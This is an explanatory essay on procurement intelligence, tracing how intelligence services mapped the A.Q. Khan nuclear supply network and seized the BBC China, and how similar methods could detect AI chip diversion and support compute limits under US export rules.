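# Procurement-Network Intelligence: From the A.Q. Khan Network to AI Chip Diversion

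## Procurement intelligence, controlled goods and compute limits

Procurement intelligence is information about what a buyer purchases, from whom, through which middlemen, by what route and with whose money. Governments use it to infer the existence of programmes that buyers want to hide. It exposed the network through which the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and investigators now use it to find advanced AI chips that reach China through third countries in violation of US export rules. If states ever agreed to limit how much AI computing power each may have, this information might also help check whether they complied.

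Procurement intelligence can point to a programme before anyone has found its buildings, or even built them. Satellites, cameras and inspectors observe a place, so somebody must first know where to look. The weakness of procurement intelligence is that it shows what was bought but not how it is used. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists it with satellites, human sources and short-notice inspections among the methods that reach beyond a state's declared sites. Agencies mostly collect it from informants, seized shipments and exchanges with other intelligence services. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was an exception because it required Iran to report a wide range of its nuclear-related purchases to an oversight body.

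A Syrian case in Baker's survey shows how such evidence works. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral that can serve as radiation shielding. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify states' nuclear declarations, that the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the end use as acid filtration. The buyer stopped the deliveries after a building at Dair Alzour was destroyed, which the IAEA judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. Hospitals do need shielding, so the barite alone would have proved nothing, but the stated use contradicted the shipping documents and the timing of the deliveries fitted a suspect site.

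### One purchase from order to delivery

Suppose that in the summer of 2025 an AI developer in Chengdu wants to buy 64 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a total of 512 chips. The seller would need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient, and the US government would almost certainly refuse to grant one.

The developer pays an agent, who registers a company in Kuala Lumpur with a website, a rented office and no other customers. This is a front company, which buys or ships goods to hide who really wants them. It orders the servers from a manufacturer in Taiwan and signs a form naming itself as the end user, the party that will run the machines, at a data centre in Johor. If the form were true, the sale would need no US licence, because in 2025 the US government was not enforcing a licence requirement for ordinary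 Malaysian buyers, but the lie about the end user makes the sale illegal.

The developer's money passes through a trading firm in Singapore. The manufacturer flies the servers to Kuala Lumpur, where a freight forwarder relabels the crates, writes new papers describing the contents as ordinary computer parts, and sends them on to Hong Kong. A lorry then takes the crates over the border to Chengdu. Moving goods through an intermediate port or country is called transshipment, and most of it is innocent. This shipment is also diversion, because the servers have gone to a user and a country other than the declared ones.

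Nearly every step left a written record. The Malaysian company registry has a founding date, the manufacturer has an order and a list of serial numbers, the banks have records of the payments, and the forwarder and customs offices have shipping papers. No one holds all of these records, and the registry entry looks unremarkable until someone compares it with the Hong Kong waybill. The records end once the developer switches the servers on, and an analyst could not tell from them whether the servers are training a model for weapons design or running a translation service.

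### Centrifuges and chips

A centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and a weapons programme needs thousands of them. A state that cannot make the high-strength rotors, magnets, bearings and the electronics that hold the speed steady has to buy them abroad from a fairly small set of firms. A large AI cluster similarly depends on thousands or tens of thousands of AI chips (also called accelerators), which are processors built for training and running AI models, and few companies design them. The research group Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers five designers, Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Analysts look for repeated purchases, because a single magnet or server means very little, but a buyer who needs thousands has to keep returning to the market.

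Both kinds of goods also have legitimate uses. Baker points out that centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can be rearranged to produce weapons material. The overlap is wider for chips, since the same server can run video recommendations or train a frontier model.

AI chips differ from centrifuge parts in sales volume. Centrifuge parts are specialised and sell in small numbers, so a manufacturer who receives a large enquiry from an unknown trading company has reason to question it. AI chips are a mass-market product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published earlier in 2026, already put the cumulative world total at more than the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100s. The invented order from Chengdu would be less than a hundredth of one per cent of that, and server distributors routinely fill orders of that size. Chips also lack a physical signature like that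 of uranium and plutonium, which, as Baker notes, are relatively rare and emit radiation. A hall with 512 B200s draws roughly a megawatt, no more than many factories.

Chips are easier to trace in one respect, because each comes from a known designer and carries a serial number, unlike a home-made centrifuge rotor.

Companies can also use computing power abroad without importing any goods. The Chengdu developer could have left the servers in Johor and rented them over the internet. Until November 2026, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, a Chinese company that could not legally buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. A nuclear programme has no real equivalent. Procurement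 intelligence that captured all the goods entering China would still miss some of the computing power Chinese firms use.

### Counting compute

Chips differ in power, so adding them up takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

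H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. The B200's ratio is about the same, so the Chengdu order equals a little under 1,200 H100e.

The unit is based on rated specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Nvidia's H200, for instance, counts as exactly one unit because it has the same rated arithmetic performance as the H100, although its memory is about 40 per cent faster and it does better at many tasks. The chip counts are also estimates, and most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. The totals cover delivered chips, some of which may not yet be running, and do not explicitly subtract retired chips.

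A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the AI computing power that a state or developer may hold or use. A ceiling on holdings restricts how many chips they may have, so purchase records are directly relevant to checking it. Baker imagines a limit on use, under which a training run above some high threshold of compute would need advance approval from an independent auditor. Purchase records could show that a developer had the means for such a run, but they would be weak evidence that it took place.

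Whether a shipment broke a rule and how much compute a state holds are separate questions. To establish a breach, an investigator needs the consignment, its real end user and the law in force at the time. To establish China's holdings, an analyst has to add up smuggled chips, licensed chips, older stock and Huawei's output, and decide whether to count chips rented abroad. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. The Chengdu servers broke a rule but barely change China's total, to which an H200 sold legally to a Chinese firm under licence adds one H100e.

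Proven shipments give a lower bound on what a state has. An upper bound requires an account of all the goods that exist, which smuggling cases cannot provide, however many are found.

### US chip export rules since 2022

The date of a shipment matters because the American rules have changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

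US controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced chips, computers containing them and the machinery for making them, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the test for which chips were controlled combined a chip's processing power with the speed of its links to other chips, on the theory that AI capability comes from connecting many powerful processors. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and almost the same processing power.

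In October 2023 BIS closed that route. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, the original controls had still let China buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best ones. The new test used total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, and performance density is TPP relative to chip area. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. From 17 November 2023 the licence requirement also applied to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

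Nvidia then built the H20, a weaker chip that complied with the 2023 limits. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government told it on 9 April 2025 that the H20 would also need a licence for export to China. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that on 14 April officials said the requirement would last indefinitely.

Policy loosened on 15 January 2026. Until then BIS had reviewed applications for chips like the H200 under a presumption of denial, meaning that it would refuse them unless something exceptional spoke in their favour. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies; the B200, at about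 36,000 TPP, does not. The conditions are heavy:

- shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its American customers have received;
- an independent US laboratory must test samples from the shipments;
- the applicant must list remote users in China and seven other places, including users whose parent company is based there.

The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap would let China acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, at an effective export fee of 25 per cent.

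Actual sales also depended on Beijing. In August 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

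Exporters had begun to ask whether the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, had absorbed it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security then declined to enforce the new scheme. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent does. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

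The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the newest rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The rule exempts companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter reports the sales, but the front company in Kuala Lumpur would now have to apply for a licence.

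The same rule also covers renting. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, another state under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million TPP at one centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s, so the Chengdu developer could no longer simply rent its 512 chips in Johor. The control also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Centres already serving them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

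The data-centre control exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. An exemption by use complicates procurement intelligence, because servers for a recommender look the same on an invoice as servers for training a frontier model. But the rule also makes exporters, foundries and data centres investigate who owns their customers, which should create new records.

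All of these controls are American law. BIS issued the January rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the US government can tighten or relax it without any other country's consent. China has accepted none of the controls. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Because there is no agreed international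 compute limit, China breaks no commitment on how much compute it may hold when it has B200s that were smuggled into Chengdu in violation of US law.

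## How intelligence services mapped the Khan network

As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Libya had promised not to build nuclear weapons, a kind of commitment China has not made on AI chips. Yet from 1997 Libya negotiated in secret to buy a complete uranium-enrichment plant from the traders around A.Q. Khan. American and British intelligence services worked out who the traders were, and much of what they were making for Libya, before the plant existed. The network had made its first known sale in 1987, but the services did not understand until about 2000 that it had become an international sales business.

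### How a buyer became a seller

Khan began as a buyer. In a talk on his book, *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the BBC journalist Gordon Corera said that Khan came to Europe to study metallurgy and found a job translating documents at Urenco, a European enrichment company, just as it was introducing a new centrifuge. After India defeated Pakistan in 1971, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told his scientists to build a bomb. Khan wrote to offer his help and was told to go back to Urenco and collect what he could. By 1976 he had taken the centrifuge designs to Pakistan.

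Khan also knew which firm made each part. His list named about 100 suppliers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again*, so his agents could order components individually from firms that already made them. According to Corera, the agents visited businessmen at home with the drawings, asked for a price and then offered more, which gave the businessmen a reason to keep quiet.

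By the late 1980s Pakistan effectively had its bomb, and some of the traders who had supplied the program wanted new customers. In a Dubai hotel room in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. Several European businessmen attended but Khan did not, and he received less than a quarter of the proceeds. Iran then struggled to build the machines and came back around 1993 for finished ones.

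*Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2005) puts the first centrifuge exports to Iran at 500 P1s, an older Pakistani model with an aluminium rotor. Together they could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. Khan also offered help to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting. North Korea received centrifuge technology in exchange for missile technology.

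Sources disagree about how far Pakistan's government supported these deals. Khan confessed in 2004 that he alone was responsible, but Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubted him. The Arms Control Association article links the first Iranian sale to a nuclear cooperation agreement that Pakistan and Iran had signed in 1986. Corera thinks that Khan mostly acted for himself but that Pakistani officials had a good idea of the barter with North Korea. The article dates the end of the Iranian connection to the mid-1990s, while Corera dates it to about 1999.

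Libya's order was much larger. Libya told the IAEA it had ordered 10,000 P2 centrifuges. The P2 is a faster model with a rotor made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Each machine has roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. The network arranged to make them outside Pakistan, and every new workshop had staff, suppliers and shipping papers that investigators might trace.

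### The people and workshops in 2003

The most detailed public account of the participants is the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (20 February 2004). Much of it repeats what one participant, the Sri Lankan businessman B.S.A. Tahir, said under questioning. The table combines the press release with Albright and Hinderstein's account. Several of the roles listed were allegations when the two accounts appeared.

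| Participant | Base | Part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|---|
| A.Q. Khan | Pakistan | Negotiated with the Libyans and supplied centrifuge technology |
| B.S.A. Tahir | Dubai and Malaysia | Placed the Malaysian order and arranged shipments through Dubai |
| Friedrich Tinner | Switzerland | Allegedly prepared valves and had other parts made in Europe |
| Marco Tinner, his son | Switzerland | Owned Traco, a company through which the Malaysian factory imported machines |
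| Urs Tinner, his other son | Malaysia, 2002–2003 | Technical consultant at the Malaysian factory |
| Peter Griffin, linked to Gulf Technical Industries (GTI) | Dubai and France | Allegedly planned Machine Shop 1001, a workshop for making centrifuge parts in Libya |
| Gotthard Lerch | Switzerland | Allegedly tried to obtain pipes for that workshop from South Africa |
| Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) | Shah Alam, Malaysia | Machined stationary aluminium parts |
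| Workshops in Turkey | Turkey | Assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets, using imported subcomponents |
| Tradefin Engineering | South Africa | Built equipment for feeding uranium gas into centrifuges and withdrawing it; tried and failed to make rotors |

Tahir took over his family's Dubai business in 1985 and entered Khan's circle by winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory, where he also met the European middlemen. President George W. Bush later called him the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer", according to Dawn's *Suspect in nuclear scandal arrested*. Griffin's son Paul, who had taken over management of GTI, denied that he or his father had done anything illegal, but Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to South African prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

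The Royal Malaysia Police described a loose network without a rigid hierarchy. The division of the money in 1987 fits that description better than Bush's title for Tahir, which suggests a company with departments. The difference matters for mapping such a group because middlemen with their own suppliers could have had workshops Khan knew little about. If he had run the network like a company, his records and conversations might have led to everyone else.

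Malaysia and the United States also disagreed about SCOPE. American officials called it one of the network's largest plants. Malaysian police said that was exaggerated and described a factory with about 30 permanent staff, a single order worth some 13 million ringgit and no ability to make a complete centrifuge. Albright and Hinderstein attribute about 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya to SCOPE, which is a large share for one small factory, though other suppliers accounted for most of the order.

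The police had an awkward task, because the prime minister's son controlled SCOPE, according to Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004). Their report cleared the company, and the opposition politician Lim Kit Siang called for an all-party inquiry to make that finding credible. The police report's statements about what SCOPE's managers knew therefore deserve more caution than the delivery notes and part counts it reproduces.

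### One casing from drawing to ship

SCOPE made centrifuge casings, the stationary housings around the rotors, for Libya. Its work shows how much of a weapons programme can pass through a factory without anyone there recognising it.

Tahir first planned to make components in Turkey, but in 2001 he instead offered SCOPE a business plan for parts that he said were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. He then sent Urs Tinner as a consultant. Tinner set up the machines, handed out the drawings and took each one back once the component was finished, saying this protected trade secrets. Staff also told police that he erased the technical drawings from the factory's computer.

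Tinner recommended buying 300 tonnes of aluminium from Bikar Metal in Singapore, a subsidiary of a German company. The metal came as round bars and tubes of two common grades that needed no export licence. According to the factory's records, SCOPE's workers cut, turned and milled it into 14 types of component, although the police elsewhere give the number as 12.

SCOPE sent the goods to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. Police also found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to GTI, but Tinner had the consignment sent to a different Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. An analyst with only the note would have linked the goods to the wrong recipient.

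Albright and Hinderstein write that the network usually sent parts to Dubai under a false end-user certificate, then repackaged them and shipped them to Libya. The casings cannot have been repackaged much, because the wooden boxes still carried SCOPE's logo when officials in Italy opened five containers from the ship BBC China in October 2003. The change of sender in Dubai concealed the route. SCOPE's papers covered the shipment only as far as Aryash, and Tahir arranged the onward voyage without telling the company's management.

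The police list includes 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. The matching numbers suggest one of each for 2,208 machines, though the Arms Control Association article refers to parts for 1,000. Only someone with the whole list could see this pattern. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the parts could not positively identify them as centrifuge components. They said they would first need to know a significant portion of the whole assembly, because such parts could fit into many industrial or household products.

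### What each kind of evidence could show

The earliest leads came from Europe. Corera reports a suspicion that Dutch security agencies and the CIA were watching Khan in the 1970s but never thought him worth stopping, partly because few people believed that a developing country could master enrichment. Such leads established that Khan had access to particular drawings but could not show what he would do with them.

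The drawings became evidence again in February 2003, when IAEA inspectors entered Iran's enrichment site at Natanz. One of them, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco at the same time as Khan, and he saw that the Iranian machines matched the Urenco models he remembered, down to the millimetre. A copied design can show where the technology came from, but not which middleman sold it or which firms made the parts.

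Intercepted communications gave more direct evidence of the trade. According to the Arms Control Association article, the US National Security Agency (NSA) routinely read faxes and telexes from high-technology firms in Germany and Switzerland, looking for links to Pakistan. European authorities monitored businessmen's phones and order books, and one of them told Corera he knew that every deal he did with Khan was watched. An intercept of this kind may identify the seller, the part, the price and the delivery address. It does not identify the real customer if the address is a trading company in Dubai, and a request for aluminium tubing does not show whether the seller knows what the tubing is for. Near the end of the network's operation, eavesdroppers heard the businessmen say that Khan had found another customer, and in 2006 the agencies were still not sure who it was.

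Khan's laboratory also advertised. From the late 1980s its scientists published papers on centrifuges, and at arms fairs it handed out brochures for equipment useful in running them. In 1999 the Pakistani government published export procedures listing gas centrifuges for sale. All this was public evidence that Pakistan was willing to sell, but it did not show who had responded.

The CIA posed as a seller of nuclear-related components to learn who was buying them. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan's nuclear network* reports an interview in which James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, described the method. After returning to headquarters in 1994, he set up companies abroad that looked like ordinary vendors. They supplied deliberately compromised equipment to the programmes they were meant to slow. The Tribune's report of the same interview (2025)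 adds that the companies let the CIA enter the Khan network and map it from within. No more than ten people at headquarters worked on the operation.

A sham supplier learns what a buyer still lacks, in what quantity and to what specification, but little about the parts the buyer already gets elsewhere. A purchase from the CIA also shows what the buyer wanted, but it may lead analysts to overestimate what the buyer could have found without the CIA's help.

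Recruited insiders could explain what an order was for. In a June 2004 speech, *Remarks by Deputy Director for Operations James L. Pavitt*, Pavitt (2004) credited "million dollar recruitment pitches" and covert entries (secret break-ins) with helping to expose Khan. He headed the CIA's clandestine service, so he had reason to praise its work, and he gave no names.

The best-known candidates are the Tinners. Swissinfo reported that Urs Tinner, after his release from prison, said he had told the CIA in 2003 that Libya was about to receive equipment for making a bomb. The CIA had not commented. Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Tidbit* (2010) relayed a radio report that a Swiss court ruling confirmed the brothers' work for the agency, but noted that it was unclear how. WHYY's *Peddling armageddon*, an account of research by the journalist Douglas Frantz, describes a CIA man code-named Mad Dog, which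 was Lawler's nickname, recruiting a Swiss machinist with drinks, dinners and blackmail.

Much of the evidence that might settle the matter is gone. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the Tinner family, including nuclear weapon plans. It said the plans must not fall into the wrong hands. The parliamentary oversight committee examined that decision in *Fall Tinner* (2009).

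An insider in Urs Tinner's position could have been very valuable. He handled the drawings at SCOPE and knew the quantities, and the Royal Malaysia Police wrote that only he and Tahir were said to know about the arrangements for Libya. But he would have seen only one factory, and his word needed checking because he had his own conduct to defend. Police say that when he left in October 2003, he took his personnel file and the hard disk of his computer. They concluded that he wanted to leave no trace, but if he was already working for the CIA, he may have had another reason for taking the disk.

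Tinner was probably not the only source on the Malaysian operation. British analysts knew by March 2002 that Khan had production facilities in Malaysia, but Tinner became a full-time consultant at SCOPE only that April, and he dates his warning about Libya to 2003. Either he was talking earlier than he has said, or the services had another source, perhaps an intercept or somebody close to Tahir.

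### Putting the fragments together

During the 1990s British intelligence had only intermittent clues that Khan was discussing sales of nuclear technology. In early 2000 it concluded that these belonged together and that he was at the centre of an international network. The later assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which brings together the findings of Britain's agencies, show the map growing:

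- in April 2000 it reported an incomplete picture of enrichment equipment going to at least one Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya;
- by September it saw the network preparing to mass-produce parts;
- in March 2002 it described Khan working through associates in Dubai, with Tahir among his helpers and production in Malaysia;
- by July 2002 it judged the network central to every aspect of Libya's nuclear weapons programme.

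The services were also receiving details of banks and shipping companies. By the second half of 2003 they could follow the supply chain from the Malaysian factory towards Libya.

American and British agencies followed the same plan, and the British agencies decided early to share everything at working level, however sensitive. Intelligence agencies normally restrict each secret to those who need it, but the Khan case depended on connecting information about a factory, a trader and a customer. An officer who knew only about the factory would have seen only a report about aluminium parts. Luck also helped, though British officials did not say what the lucky break was.

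A US presidential commission on WMD intelligence later compared what American agencies had believed about Libya with what inspectors found. In *Case Study: Libya* (2005), the commission judged that penetrating the Khan network had provided invaluable information, while technical intelligence, such as satellite images, had contributed little on the nuclear programme. It found that by 2000 the agencies had information that centrifuge shipments from the network were bound for Libya. That matches the British dates, but British and American agencies exchange reports and may well have relied on the same source.

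The commission also warned that analysts had sometimes treated the purchase of equipment as proof that Libya could make it work. Analysts knew far more about who was supplying Libya than about what Libyan engineers could do with the equipment.

### Why the warnings took so long to add up

The orders made commercial sense to most suppliers. The Royal Malaysia Police believed that some suppliers, mostly Europeans who had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, knew the parts might be for centrifuges. Others did not, because similar parts are used in oil drilling and water treatment. SCOPE's staff thought Tahir's order was for oil and gas, and Bikar sold a Malaysian engineering company metal that was not under export controls. Neither the firms nor their governments had an obvious reason to report a threat.

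Intelligence analysts already had many of these names, but they had linked them to Pakistan's own bomb program. "We were very slow," Lawler said in The Statesman; the agency had not imagined that Khan would start selling abroad. A centrifuge part sent from Germany to a trader in Dubai looks the same whether it is meant for Pakistan or Iran. Analysts who expected it to go to Pakistan would have had no reason to look for another buyer.

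Low opinions of the customers made this worse. The WMD Commission found that before 1999, American analysts saw Libya as an "inept bungler" without the industry or scientists for a nuclear programme. That was a fair assessment of Libya's laboratories, but it missed the possibility that Libya might buy a whole plant, with technical help included.

There had nevertheless been warnings about sales. Western agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran's centrifuge programme, and UN inspectors discovered Khan's offer to Iraq in the mid-1990s. Senator John Glenn had publicly warned that Pakistani weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran. Albright and Hinderstein conclude that the United States and its allies failed to act on such hints.

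The main dispute about the case is whether intelligence services failed to see the network or chose not to look. The Arms Control Association article argues that US intelligence tracked Khan for more than two decades while Washington turned a "blind eye" because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and later against al-Qaeda. The Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005) says US intelligence did not detect Khan's supply to other states. Lawler blamed limited resources and competing Cold War crises.

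These accounts concern different facts, so they conflict less than they seem to. American officials knew a great deal about Pakistan's purchases in the 1980s, and politics explains why they did so little about them. The evidence that they understood the sales business then is much weaker. But politics probably also affected what they knew. If they had arrested or questioned the European suppliers in the 1980s, they might have learned of the Iranian deal years earlier.

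Accounts also differ on when the pursuit began. Pavitt called it a "decade long operation", implying a start around 1994. Bush said that American and British officers had pieced the picture together over several years, according to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*. Corera thinks the agencies lost track of Khan in the 1990s, just as his sales were growing. Lawler's account may explain the difference. He began operations against procurement networks in the mid-1990s, concentrated first on Iran, and later moved entirely to Khan. Pavitt may have counted the whole effort, in which case the hunt for Khan's sales network was much shorter than ten years.

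### The procedure

An investigator mapping such a network can start from any person, part or payment with a known connection to a suspect programme. Tahir would have been a good starting point, because he had sold equipment to Khan's laboratory and ran a trading business in a transshipment port. The steps are then much the same wherever one starts:

1. List the people, companies, goods and accounts in direct contact with the starting point.
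2. Record for each link what kind it is, when it existed and who or what is the evidence for it.
3. Look for a second source that does not depend on the first, and for an innocent explanation that would fit equally well.
4. Keep the links that survive, mark the doubtful ones as doubtful, and repeat the search from each new name.

The second step matters because a person's link to a company can end. Urs Tinner's connection with SCOPE ran from April 2002 to October 2003, so analysts could not infer anything about him from a shipment that left the factory in 2005.

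Two pieces of evidence from the Malaysian case show what the third step can achieve. Police found a note, allegedly signed by Peter Griffin and dated March 2001, that recommended machinery for the factory, including a particular model of Cincinnati machining centre. Tinner later bought and installed that model. The purchase supports the note, and together they connect Griffin to the factory's planning. They do not show that he knew what the factory would make, since an engineer might recommend a common machine for many kinds of work. The link between SCOPE and the Libyan cargo is stronger. The factory's records showed parts going to Dubai, and boxes with its logo were found in containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai to Libya.

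The Malaysian police findings were only partly independent of CIA and MI6 intelligence. Officers from the two services briefed the police about Tahir and SCOPE on 10 November 2003, and the police investigated on that basis. British officials later cited the police findings as verification of their own intelligence. That is reasonable for the delivery notes and factory records, which the police found themselves. The parts of the police report that only repeat what the two services had told them add no confirmation, and Tahir's statements need support from another source.

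The intelligence services still had an incomplete picture of the network in October 2003. The BBC China also carried centrifuge parts from Turkey, which went on to Libya because nobody had identified them. According to Tahir's statement to the police, two weeks later he arranged a shipment of Turkish electrical cabinets and voltage regulators through Dubai, and it also reached Libya.

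## When to keep watching and when to stop a shipment

By the summer of 2003, American and British intelligence services could follow centrifuge parts from the SCOPE factory in Malaysia towards Libya, and they had to decide whether to stop them. Stopping a cargo would keep it out of Libya but might warn everyone in Khan's network. If they let it pass, Libya would get the parts, but the services would protect their sources and might discover more of the network. Since 2000 they had mostly chosen to watch, but in October 2003 they stopped a ship, the BBC China.

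### The voyage of the BBC China

British intelligence received a tip in August 2003 that a shipment would leave Malaysia for Libya, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). The CIA had by then penetrated SCOPE, and spy satellites followed five containers to Dubai, according to a news report quoted in OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*. There the network relabelled the contents as used machinery and loaded them onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. US officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003) said they discovered the ship's cargo only in late September. The services may have tracked the containers from Malaysia and learned later which ship would carry them from Dubai.

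They waited until the ship had passed through the Suez Canal. The German authorities and the owner, a Hamburg shipping company, then cooperated in diverting it, and a US Navy vessel escorted it to port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). The port was Taranto, in southern Italy, and the ship was less than two days from Libya. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) repeats one account that American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and that US military trucks drove the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby. Tobey's *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017) dates the diversion to 3 October, while RUSI and the Malaysian police give 4 October.

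The Royal Malaysia Police list contains nine types of part, totalling 25,442 pieces. US officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, although SCOPE's entire order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. The network's mark-up may explain much of the difference. Tobey writes that the manifest described the goods as "used machine parts", but the officials quoted in HeraldNet said the cargo was not on the manifest.

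The operation depended on consent. A state generally may not board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas without permission from the state whose flag it flies, but it can inspect a ship that has entered one of its own ports. The owner agreed to send the BBC China to Taranto, so nobody needed to board it at sea. Germany consented as the owner's home country and Italy as the country where the inspection took place. If the owner had refused, the Americans would have had less than two days to find another legal route.

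### Whether it was a PSI operation

President George W. Bush had launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003, four months before the seizure. Participating countries promise to help stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. The initiative is voluntary and has no formal structure. It gives governments no new legal powers, as Boese (2005) points out in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*.

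When the seizure became public on 31 December 2003, US officials called it the first interdiction under the PSI. Their statements that week are poor evidence, because the officials also said that Libya's continuing interest in nuclear arms had surprised Washington, although American agencies had known since 2000 that centrifuge shipments were bound for Libya.

Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser and later secretary of state, repeated the claim for more than a year. On 27 May 2005 she credited the PSI with stopping the cargo, which she wrongly said came from North Korea. Four days later she said only that the initiative had provided a "framework for action". John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, had already told Boese on 25 May that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan.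 A foreign official told Boese that it was "in the spirit of PSI" but not a PSI operation.

CIA officers disagreed about how much the PSI had helped them stop the BBC China. George Tenet, the agency's director, wrote in his memoir that catching the ship had "almost nothing to do with that program". Stephen Kappes, who led the agency's talks with Libya, told Tobey that the PSI was the reason they could get the ship into harbour. Tobey thinks the services would almost certainly have stopped the ship without the PSI, but that it was easier because Germany and Italy had joined the initiative at the start.

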